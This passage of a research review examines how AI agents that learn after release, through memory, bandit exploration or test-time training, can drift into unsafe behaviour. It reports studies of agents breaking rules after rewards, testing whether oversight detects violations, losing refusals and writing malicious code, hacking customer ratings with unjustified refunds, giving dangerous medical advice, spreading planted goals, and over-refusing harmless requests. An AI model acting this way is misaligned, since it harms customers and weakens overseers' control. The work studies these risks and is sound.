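In a simplified case, let u be the single number 1 in every situation, let α be 1, and let A_a start at 1, so that the bonus after n uses is 1/√(1 + n). The refund agent has asked for a photograph 99 times, with an estimated reward of 0.7, so that action scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The agent has never refunded immediately, so an immediate refund has a bonus of 1. Its starting estimate is 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.3, and the agent tries it. If the refund earns nothing, its score falls to about 0.86, which is still above 0.8, so the agent tries it again. If the second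 refund also earns nothing, the score falls to about 0.68, and the agent goes back to asking for photographs.

The formula doesn't measure how bad a failure could be, so a harmless question and a ruinous payment get the same bonus if the agent is equally uncertain about them. This bonus is the opposite of the pessimism that Ebtekar and Cohen gave their agent.

Yu and colleagues tested *OLIVIA* on four sets of tool-use tasks with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools. On one set, Qwen3-4B scored 0.272 without learning, 0.307 with a method that kept written notes, and 0.366 with *OLIVIA*. The note-keeping method was slightly better in one of the eight comparisons. A moderate α worked best. Every reward was based on a list of correct tools, so wrong guesses didn't affect any users.

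Exploration can also happen by accident, because random sampling can lead the same model to different actions on the same complaint. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) therefore tests the sampling method together with the model, prompt and tools. It searches for unsafe sequences of actions that this combination can reach, which a single safety rate can miss. If the refund agent skips the receipt check once in 2,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has a 78% chance of missing it. With 10,000 customers a day, the agent skips the check about five times daily, and if it also keeps notes on what worked, each skip becomes an unplanned experiment.

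A company can explore with agents that don't learn at all. In a live A/B test, it gives one frozen version to half its users and another to the rest, compares the results and keeps the better one. The company does the learning, but half its users get the worse version while the test runs. Unlike an agent whose behavior varies by accident, the company can choose who takes part, limit the stakes and stop early.

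### Notes, monthly retraining and a closed maths problem

Under this definition, an agent that learns only by keeping notes is exploring if it records how its own uncertain actions turned out, as with the skipped receipt check. Recording a fact that someone supplied, such as "This customer is vegetarian", doesn't count as exploring.

Suppose instead that a developer retrains the refund agent every month on logs of how its refunds turned out. The agent is frozen between updates, but the refunds it is uncertain about are still exploratory because their outcomes are used to train the next version. The delay leaves time for a release gate and for people to remove bad lessons, but it also postpones good ones. If 1,000 complaints of a new kind arrive each day, the agent handles about 30,000 of them before its first correction. If the developer trained it only on answers written by human clerks,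 the agent would be learning from demonstrations, and its own refunds would not count as exploration.

This makes the definition broad, since most companies learn something from their logs. It is still useful if we also ask how many uncertain actions a product takes and how much harm the worst of them could do.

A failed attempt at a closed maths problem does almost no harm. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports automated searches on problems that include circle packing, the task of fitting circles into a space without overlap. The search usually tried to improve the best program found so far, but in some runs it turned to other earlier programs 20% or 30% of the time. No rate was best for every model and task, and a poor choice wasted computing time, but the attempts affected nothing outside the search. If a developer later uses the adapted model for other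 work, the model could carry over a wrong lesson from the search.

### Do language models explore too little for this to matter?

Much of the research from 2026 finds that language models explore too little, which suggests that the risk might be small in practice. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find good solutions to three kinds of hidden problem. One was a curve with a single tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. With 48 queries, a few lines of code reached 97% of the maximum reward by scattering 80% of the queries and then searching around the best point. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, averaged 72% with 48 queries, but 85% with only 36. Weaker models often found a low peak early and spent the rest of their queries near it.

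Splitting the same 48 queries among independent runs and keeping the best result usually helped. On a branching search problem, four short runs raised GPT-5's score from 63% to 94%. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that a single run could in principle do at least as well, so the gain came from compensating for poor exploration. Periodic summaries that listed the gaps in the search so far also helped the one model the researchers tested them on.

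Other experiments found the same early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two peers over 50 rounds. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) traces 75% of one model's failures and 85% of another's to giving up or answering too soon. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), where agents had to work out which item a user meant, 70–92% of the stronger models' failures came before they had found the right item. In the last two papers, though, exploring means looking at more images or files, which carries little danger.

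Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that the names of actions can lead language models to choose badly, a problem conventional learning algorithms don't have. The models repeatedly chose among three options that gave 75, 50 or 25 points on average. Regret ranged from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. A standard algorithm that ignores names had a regret of 0.15. Qwen3-32B did about as well when the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", its regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story used to present the task. OLMo-3.1-32B reached 1.00 in one of the stories. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less easily misled, and its regret with these names was at most 0.27.

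An agent that explores little can therefore still be unsafe. It might pick a badly named tool, get a tolerable result and never try another, having learned the wrong lesson from one exploratory action. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when rewards were negative. A shop that scores failed cases below zero could therefore get an agent that experiments most when things are already going badly.

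Stronger models also explore far better. Ye and colleagues listed the places, objects and possible actions that a thorough explorer should find in each of their worlds. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average, GPT-4.1 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 89.5%. *ExplorationBench* (September 2026) tested ten newer systems on invented worlds with misleading manuals. One world is a programming language in which the command to print 100 prints 127. Systems ran their own test programs for four rounds and then solved new problems without tools. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 3.8% to 89.0% in its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 11.0% to 88.1%.

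But they were not reliable. Three runs of Kimi K3 under identical conditions ended with scores ranging from 5.7% to 79.0%. In 6 of the 30 runs on the programming language, the system finished at least three points below its earlier score. Two copies of an agent could therefore explore the same shop and form very different ideas of how it works. There is good evidence that small and older models explore too little, but that is a poor reason to expect the strongest models to be safe.

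Developers are also training models to explore more. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training on tasks made exploration worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. They then added one exploration attempt for every five task attempts and rewarded the model for the share of listed items it found. Average task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore before starting. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* uses a more direct method, which deletes the last attempt after a wrong answer in training, adds a prompt to keep exploring and forces another tool call.

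Simply telling agents to explore lowered their success on phone tasks in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and training method that Hua and colleagues tested. Their own method rewards an exploratory action if the information it yields should improve later decisions. It discounts that benefit because the agent needs at least two steps to get it, so exploring is worthwhile only when the agent lacks information. With this method, their largest model completed 82% of the phone tasks, compared with 62% for the best rival training method.

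Both groups compare several attempts from the same starting point, so their training depends on resets, and neither reward penalizes damage. Agents could carry habits from this training into products that can't be reset. Learning to undo actions should help where they can be undone. Hua and colleagues warn that more capable exploration could increase risks in real systems if developers don't constrain it enough.

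### The Alignment Tipping Process

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether experience after release can wear away rules that a model learned in training. In one route, which they call "self-interested exploration", an agent breaks a rule, gets a higher reward and becomes more likely to break it again.

Han and colleagues wrote 16 role-play settings in which breaking a rule earned a higher reward than following it. In one, a taxi driver earns $13 a day on a fast route and $12 on the slow route that the platform requires. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with two versions of each that they had trained to follow the rules. One version learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO), and the other from rewards that compared several answers to the same prompt (GRPO). Each model faced 64 new prompts for six rounds, with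 its earlier choices and rewards added to the prompt each time. The weights did not change during the test, so this history served as a simple memory.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each version broke the rule. The last two columns give each trained version's advantage, in percentage points, over its untrained counterpart in the same round.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 6 | Advantage, round 1 | Advantage, round 6 |
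|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 57.8 | | |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 29.7 | 43.8 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 23.4 | 46.9 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 73.4 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 18.8 | 45.3 | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 7.8 | 20.3 | 42.2 | 53.1 |

All six versions broke the rules more often by the end. Han and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training eroded, and describe it as nearly gone for the DPO version of Llama. But that compares its last round with the untrained model's first, and the untrained model also got worse. When trained and untrained models are compared within the same round, the benefit fell substantially in only one of the four trained versions. The numbers are also small. The most robust version broke the rule on 5 prompts at first and on 13 by the end.

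Most of this is not exploration in the sense defined here, because the model already knows the payoff. The taxi prompt includes both incomes and an instruction to maximize income, so a model that takes the fast route is acting on that information. The only real uncertainty is enforcement, since the prompt doesn't make the platform's review schedule certain. After a violation, the model reads that supervision did not detect it. The first violation is therefore exploration, because it tests whether anyone is checking, and later violations increasingly exploit what the model learned. A learning agent in a real job could learn the same bad lesson, that violations go undetected. But these settings were ethically neutral by design, so the first violation hurt nobody.

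A second test, on maths problems, comes closer to showing a model learning the wrong lesson from experience. Qwen3-8B could answer directly at a cost of 1 unit or run code at a cost of 3. After successive rounds of easy problems, it faced hard ones. Over four rounds, the GRPO version's use of code on the hard problems fell from 8% to zero, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. Giving up code can explain at most 8 points of that 29-point drop, because the model had used code on only 8% of the problems to begin with. Han and colleagues also blame shallow habits that the model picked up from the easy problems, which would have to account for most of the rest.

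Their experiments on "imitative strategy diffusion", the spread of rule-breaking from agent to agent, fit the definition better. Eight agents chose at the same time whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough joined. Under one set of rules, success multiplied everyone's capital by 1.2, while failure multiplied the colluders' capital by 0.8 and left the others' unchanged. No agent could know what the other seven would do, and all eight saw the choices and results before the next round.

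When collusion needed four participants to succeed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 35.7% of the GRPO-trained agents. After a single success, every GRPO-trained agent colluded in the next round. Over three rounds, collusion grew when it needed two or four participants and shrank, often to almost nothing, when it needed six or eight. The agents were therefore responding to results, not just drifting towards collusion as the prompt grew longer.

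The word "collusion" makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. In the published example, the agents decide whether to put money into a shared pool, and if enough of them do, everyone gains, including those who kept their money. The behaviour that spread in this example was a sensible investment, but the experiment is still good evidence that one lucky result can change the behaviour of a whole group of agents within a round.

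## Agents that store lessons in memory

The eight colluding agents read one another's results in their prompts, and those results disappeared when the experiment ended. An agent with stored memory can use a result months later with a different customer.

### The memory loop

Most memory systems follow the loop that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe formally. For the refund agent, it works like this:

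1. The agent acts. A customer complains about a dented kettle, and the agent refunds it without asking for a photograph. The full record of messages and actions is called a trajectory, τ.
2. The agent receives feedback, r. Here it is a five-star rating.
3. A language model, often the agent's own, condenses τ and r into a short lesson, E, such as "Refunding dented kettles at once leads to high ratings."
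4. The software adds E to a store of lessons, M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}.
5. When a new request x arrives, a search program retrieves the few lessons that seem most relevant, M(x).
6. The software puts these lessons into the prompt with the request, and the model produces its answer, y = π_θ([x; M(x)]).

The weights, θ, don't change. A lesson affects the answer only by changing the input, so it has no effect if the search program doesn't retrieve it.

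In an online system, this loop keeps running while people use the agent. In an offline system, the developer builds the store beforehand and doesn't change it afterward. An agent with a fixed store is a frozen system because use doesn't change its notes, even though they came from experience.

Memory can make agents much better at their jobs. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested Spark, a memory system made by their own company, on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The memory began empty, and the agent attempted every task four times. After each attempt, it found out only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote down one rule. With the model Mistral Large, this raised the average success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the same 700 or so policy documents but had no memory. When the agent also received the correct actions after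 each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. Some of that gain came from repeating tasks after seeing the answers.

Spark saves a lesson only after the attempt ends and feedback arrives, so a confident guess mid-conversation can't become a rule. If the attempt failed and the feedback included no correction, the agent is allowed to record only what to avoid. These precautions improve the lessons, but they come too late to prevent a bad action. They also depend on good feedback. In this experiment, a program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the right state, which is far more reliable than a customer's rating.

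### A coding agent that stopped refusing

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how memory affects safety. One experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its earlier attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on 50 software problems. The researchers then added its accumulated strategies to the prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware.

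With memory, the agent refused 87 of 160 harmful test requests (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%). Its attack success rate, the share of these requests it carried out, rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). It neither refused nor carried out the other 40. Memory also made the agent better at its real work, raising the number of software problems it solved from 23 to 30 out of 50.

Adding memory changed the system prompt as well as supplying the lessons. The prompt went from one sentence that described the model as a helpful coding assistant to a much longer text that encouraged the model to use strategies from successful tasks to complete the current one. Shao and colleagues report no test of this encouragement without the lessons, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

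The same paper reports a similar decline with a different memory system, AgentNet, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B. Refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. It also tested two models on 30 tasks that required a broken tool. With memory, each model invented a result in three more cases than without it, a difference too small to mean much.

### Forty cases with invented memories

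Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They invented the agent's memories, each of which listed how often every available action had succeeded and gave examples of past successes and failures.

In one customer service case, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy had succeeded 2% of the time. Success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a full refund. In a medical case, sending people to the emergency room had a success rate of 1% because earlier users had complained about needless trips to hospital. When a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, the same model recommended rest and steady breathing.

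The table shows how many of the ten replies in each field human judges found unsafe in one run.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
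| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Shao and colleagues report that the models chose unsafe actions in more than 60% of cases on average. GPT-5 did so in about a third of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. The models chose unsafe actions least often in finance, perhaps because obvious danger or illegality makes them more cautious. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to advise a user on stealing from their grandmother's retirement account, even though the memory showed that risky investments had pleased customers.

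Shao and colleagues call this behaviour deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues high ratings at the expense of what the customer or the company needs. The experiment is good evidence that bad memories can lead models to make absurd decisions. But the agents explored nothing, since the researchers had made up both the past actions and their results, and a real shop would rarely have statistics this extreme. Shao and colleagues found no unsafe replies when the memory was empty, but they had asked the AI judge whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision, and it could hardly answer yes for an agent with no memories.

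### A rewarded refund

In another experiment, the service agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-72B, started with no memories and built up its own over 100 rounds. A second AI agent played customers, and a third rated the service. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues gave the service agent ten test queries.

The agent's safety held until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned from this to associate refunds with high ratings, and came to prefer refunds regardless of what the customer had asked.

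This agent was exploring, because it couldn't be sure how the customer would rate the refund, and the result changed what it did later. The refund would have cost a real shop money, and the agent learned the wrong lesson from the high rating. Such a fast change is a problem for testers, because an agent that passes at round 50 can fail at round 60. In contrast, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually in models that trained themselves by changing their weights.

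The evidence for this sudden collapse is thin. Shao and colleagues describe one run with simulated customers and only ten queries per test. It is also hard to judge how realistic the ratings were, because the only rating prompt they published is for a sales conversation about a drone, in which the customer gives high scores only to a salesperson who lies.

### Labelling memories as reference only

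Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy: telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 20 of the 72 refusals it had lost, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Across the 40 invented cases, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The label barely reduces performance, and SE-Agent still solved 60% of its software problems with it. But the lessons remain in the prompt, and the model still has to recognize when one doesn't apply. Shao and colleagues conclude that developers will also need better ways of choosing which memories to retrieve, and models trained to resist bad ones.

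### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled study of seven models that had learned only from harmless tasks. In their offline experiments, a system called Agent Workflow Memory extracted reusable procedures from completed tasks. Web agents learned from 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and household agents learned from 269 tasks in a simulated home. For each new request, the system retrieved three lessons.

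The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after the agents received these memories. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 test cases, and the household test has 269 dangerous instructions.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
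| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 in the household. Some individual differences are small (Claude's rise on BrowserART amounts to six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Even without memory, the agents were far from safe. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current agents.

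The online experiments used ReasoningBank, a system that adds lessons after every task. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55% on Agent-SafetyBench. That difference is about 20 test cases in a single run, though Zhao and colleagues present it as a continuing decline in safety.

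To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the results, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of about the same length for five models. On BrowserART, the lessons had raised attack success by an average of 12 points, while the extra instructions raised it by only 1.4. In the household setting, the lessons had raised it by 6.5 points, and the extra instructions made almost no difference.

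This control, which the SE-Agent experiment lacked, makes prompt length an unlikely cause. But the replacement text wasn't neutral, because GPT-4o wrote it by elaborating on the original instructions and could add clarifications and constraints that made the agent a little more careful. Lessons of the same length about an unrelated subject would have been a better comparison.

### A bias towards acting

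Zhao and colleagues think that harmless lessons do damage because they are almost all about how to complete tasks. In one of their published prompts, a user asks the household agent to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. According to the retrieved lessons, the agent should concentrate on the objects the task requires and find an object before trying to use it, and unnecessary steps may do no harm. This advice is reasonable for switching on a lamp, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to do the task at all.

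Three annotators examined cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a general procedure, such as opening something and putting an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some circumstances, such as lighting a flame. In other cases, the agent had failed because its output was in the wrong format, and the lesson supplied the right one. These formatting cases made up at most 17% of the BrowserART cases for any model, but between 18% and 39% of the household cases. The agents in them had become competent enough to do harm, not less cautious, so the rise in attack success partly measures better performance.

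Household agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time were also consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by having the agent retrieve fewer lessons, though it would probably perform somewhat worse.

### Memories of refusing

A deployed agent will also receive harmful requests, and it can remember how it dealt with them. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to GPT-4o's lessons from harmless tasks. When they stored only cases in which the agent had carried out the harmful task, attack success kept rising. Storing refusals greatly reduced the rise, even when they were mixed with cases in which the agent had complied. But the agent then refused more harmless tasks too, so it completed fewer of them. If the refund agent remembers correctly turning away a fraudster, it might also turn away honest customers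 with similar stories.

A memory designed for safety had the same problem. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard that screens an agent's requests and learns from new attacks. The learning guard reduced the success rate of one persuasion attack by 39.4 percentage points compared with a frozen copy. By the end, though, it was wrongly refusing more harmless requests in 11 of 12 test streams, and in one its false refusal rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

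Some memories can improve both safety and usefulness. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a household agent stores lessons about hazards and when to deal with them. At first, basic lessons raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 17.8% to 20.0% but lowered the share it completed at all from 63.3% to 60.0%. The agent tended to remove hazards too early, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full. Its timing improved as it compared successful attempts with repeated failures, and its results rose steadily over 60 training episodes. The effect of memory on safety therefore depends largely on which lessons the system looks for.

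### Agents that become safer during a session

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that ordinary tasks can make agents safer. The agents completed up to 20 harmless tasks, such as checking a bank balance or reading an email, then received a harmful request in the same session. The test included 400 harmful requests and seven open models.

Every model was least safe at the start of a session. After 20 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B handled 57.8% of harmful requests safely, up from 5.7% at the start. The safest model, Gemma-4-26B, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. Most of the gain often came within the first few tasks, so Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users can access it.

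Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result on the same benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, but their agents received a very different kind of experience, so the two findings may not conflict.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Short lessons from earlier tasks | The full record of tasks in the current session |
| How the system chooses it | By relevance to the new request | At random, from tasks that use the same tools |
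| How the prompt presents it | As guidance for the current task | As earlier parts of the conversation |
| Does it last beyond the session? | Yes | No |
| Result on Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success rose by 2 to 7 points | Safety rose by 3 to 16 points |

Both results can be true because each group started with an agent that had no history and added something different. Sun and colleagues also found a clue to why the effects differ. They kept the earlier requests in the conversation but replaced the agent's replies with agreeable phrases, random text or nothing. Llama-3.3-70B then handled between 75% and 86% of harmful requests safely, compared with 62% with its real replies. When they kept the real replies and replaced the requests with random text, the share it handled safely barely changed, rising from 24% to 26%.

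For this model, the protection came mainly from seeing a series of ordinary requests, and the record of its own actions may even have weakened it. Zhao and colleagues drew their stored lessons from similar records of completed actions. If such records do weaken the protection, that would explain both results, but this is not yet well established, and the difference was much smaller for some other models. Artificial replies also taught some agents to answer in words without using their tools, which prevents harm but also prevents most useful work.

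Neither group tested an agent with both stored lessons and a series of earlier tasks in the same session. That combination matters because an agent that starts a new session with its memory loaded has the lessons but not the protective history of earlier tasks. A longer session doesn't guarantee safety either. The agents that Han and colleagues tested broke more rules over six rounds when their history included rewards for breaking rules.

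### Which experiments involved exploration

An experiment can show that stored text changes an agent's behaviour without showing that exploration is dangerous. Whether it shows both depends on where the text came from.

| Experiment | Source of the experience | Did the agent explore? |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, SE-Agent | Its own attempts at software problems | Yes, on harmless tasks |
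| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Invented by the researchers | No |
| Shao and colleagues, service agent | Its own replies to simulated customers | Yes, including a harmful refund |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Procedures from a fixed set of harmless tasks | Only before the store was complete |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Its own attempts at harmless tasks | Yes, on harmless tasks |
| Tablan and colleagues | Its own attempts at a simulated bank | Yes, with harmful mistakes possible |
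| Sun and colleagues | Earlier tasks in the same session | Not in a way that lasted |

In most of these experiments, the agent explored on harmless tasks and then received a harmful request. The results show that lessons from safe exploration can make an agent less safe later. They don't show how much damage exploration itself would do, since every mistake happened in a simulation or test environment. Only the service agent experiment traced how a harmful exploratory action produced a lesson that led to further harmful actions.

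A bias towards acting could also increase exploration risk directly. When an agent doesn't know what an action will do, the safe alternatives are usually to stop or ask a person. If its lessons make it less likely to do either, it will take more exploratory actions. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### How lessons spread between agents

Suppose 10,000 copies of the refund agent each handle one case a day, and one case in 10,000 produces a bad lesson. If each copy has its own memory, about one copy a day stores a bad lesson. If the copies share a memory, all 10,000 can retrieve that lesson the next day. A correction can spread just as quickly, which is one reason companies want shared memory.

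Lessons can pass between models. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher when it read a memory store built by Claude Sonnet 5 than when it had no memory. Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's store. A company that replaces its model but keeps the old memory may therefore pass the old model's bad lessons to the new one.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator's bias could spread to another agent through stored answers. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that preferred long answers chose which to store. A second agent then read either these answers or answers chosen by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured the difference in the second agent's behaviour as the distance between two sets of evaluator scores, where zero means no difference. With an older DeepSeek model, the distance was 13.18.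 When a language model first merged and summarized the stored answers, the distance fell to 2.03, probably because summarizing shortens long answers.

But the distance was zero for a newer DeepSeek model and for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. These tests were small. The comparison between models used six evaluation tasks, and Claude had only one run. The exact zeros are also surprising, since different examples would normally change the length of an answer at least slightly. The study shows that a bias can spread through shared memory, but it gives little reason to think this usually happens.

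Agents can also pass ideas on in messages. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a self-spreading idea or goal in one agent's system prompt. That agent used ordinary messages to persuade others to adopt it, and agents wrote it into files, where it remained after their context windows were cleared. It didn't spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about such ideas. The researchers planted the idea, so it didn't come from exploration, but a mistaken lesson could spread the same way, for instance among coding agents that already share a file of standing notes.

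Once a lesson has spread, deleting the original may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that information can be harmless where an agent first learned it but unsafe when the agent uses it more widely. For example, the refund agent might correctly note that one regular customer didn't need a receipt. A program that tidies the memory store could combine this with similar notes into a rule that regular customers never need receipts, and another agent could copy the rule into its own instructions. Deleting the first note would leave both the rule and the copy in place. Spark has programs that merge similar lessons and derive new ones from groups of old ones, and in the bank experiments no person reviewed the results.

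Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad memory, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. Restoring an earlier version of the memory store would remove the rule, but not the copy another agent had made. To find that copy, the shop would need a record of which agents had read each lesson and which other lessons came from it.

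## Test-time training and self-training

In test-time training, a system trains on the question it has just received, changing its weights while people are using it. A change to the weights can affect every later answer, whereas a stored lesson affects an answer only if the search program retrieves it.

A new question arrives without a correct answer, so the system has to get its training signal from somewhere else. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, solved this for image classifiers by adding a side task that needs no human labels. For a blurred photograph of a dog, the method works like this:

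1. The system receives the photograph, x.
2. It rotates copies of x by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asks the model for the angle. The program knows the true angle, so it can calculate the model's error, l(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce this error: θ′ = θ − η∇l(x; θ), where η is the size of the step.
4. It names the object in the photograph using the new weights, θ′.
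5. It either restores θ or keeps θ′ as the starting point for the next photograph.

Test-time training works because both tasks use the same early layers of the model, so practice at judging the orientation of a blurred dog can also help the model recognize blurred dogs. It helps when both tasks call for similar changes to the weights. On video frames from seven classes, a model trained on both tasks but kept fixed during the test was right 42.4% of the time. Test-time training raised this to 45.2% when the weights were restored after each frame and 45.4% when the changes were kept. Keeping the changes helped much more on artificially corrupted images, where accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images.

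### Restoring or keeping the new weights

A bad update spoils only one answer if the system restores its original weights after each question, but the mistake carries over to the next question if the system keeps the updated weights. Suppose 1% of updates are bad and the system answers 1,000 questions. Restoring the weights each time limits the damage to about 10 answers. If the system keeps its updates, and in the extreme case where the first bad one spoils every answer after it, about 900 answers are spoiled on average. Later updates might correct the error, but this isn't guaranteed.

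Sun, Wang and colleagues expected that keeping the updated weights from one input to the next would help if the inputs came from the same source or from one that changed smoothly. They wrote that in this setting "forgetting is not harmful and perhaps should even be taken advantage of". That is reasonable for a camera in thickening fog, but a refund agent's next customer could ask about anything, so the agent still needs to know how to handle fraud after a run of questions about kettles.

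A system that restores its original weights after every answer doesn't learn after release in the sense used here, because it keeps none of its updates. Testers can examine it as they would a frozen system, provided they leave the updates switched on during the tests. A system that keeps its updated weights soon differs from the one they tested.

### Learning from a majority vote

Rotating a picture has no obvious equivalent for a maths problem. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, instead used the model's agreement with itself. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one, y*, as if it were correct. Each answer yᵢ then earns a reward:

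r(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm makes rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the 64 samples to save computing time. Zuo and colleagues went through each set of test questions many times and kept the changes to the model as they went, so the method is closer to a short training run on the test questions than to an adjustment before each answer.

The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2% without using an answer key. Models could also become more accurate than their own original majority vote, because as a model improves, so does its majority vote in the next round. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME fell from 0.8% to zero.

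### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle and the shop charges a $3 return fee. The refund agent samples 64 answers. Thirty subtract the fee twice and say $34, 20 correctly say $37, and the other 14 give various other amounts. $34 wins the vote, so the 30 answers that gave it each get a reward of 1 and the 20 correct answers get 0. The other 14 also get 0, and they are the only answers whose reward matches what an answer key would have given.

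In a simplified model of the next updates, each of the three groups of answers has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. An update changes the score of group i by ηpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where η is the step size, pᵢ the group's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward, which starts at 30/64. After one update with a deliberately large step of η = 1, 64 new samples would contain on average 36 wrong answers of $34 and 16 right answers of $37. After five updates, they would contain about 53 and 6.

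An agent that took a vote without training would also have refunded $34, but it would have remained just as capable of finding the right answer next time. The update makes the agent more confident in its mistake. If the shop keeps the updated weights, the agent will be more likely to subtract the fee twice when it serves the next customer.

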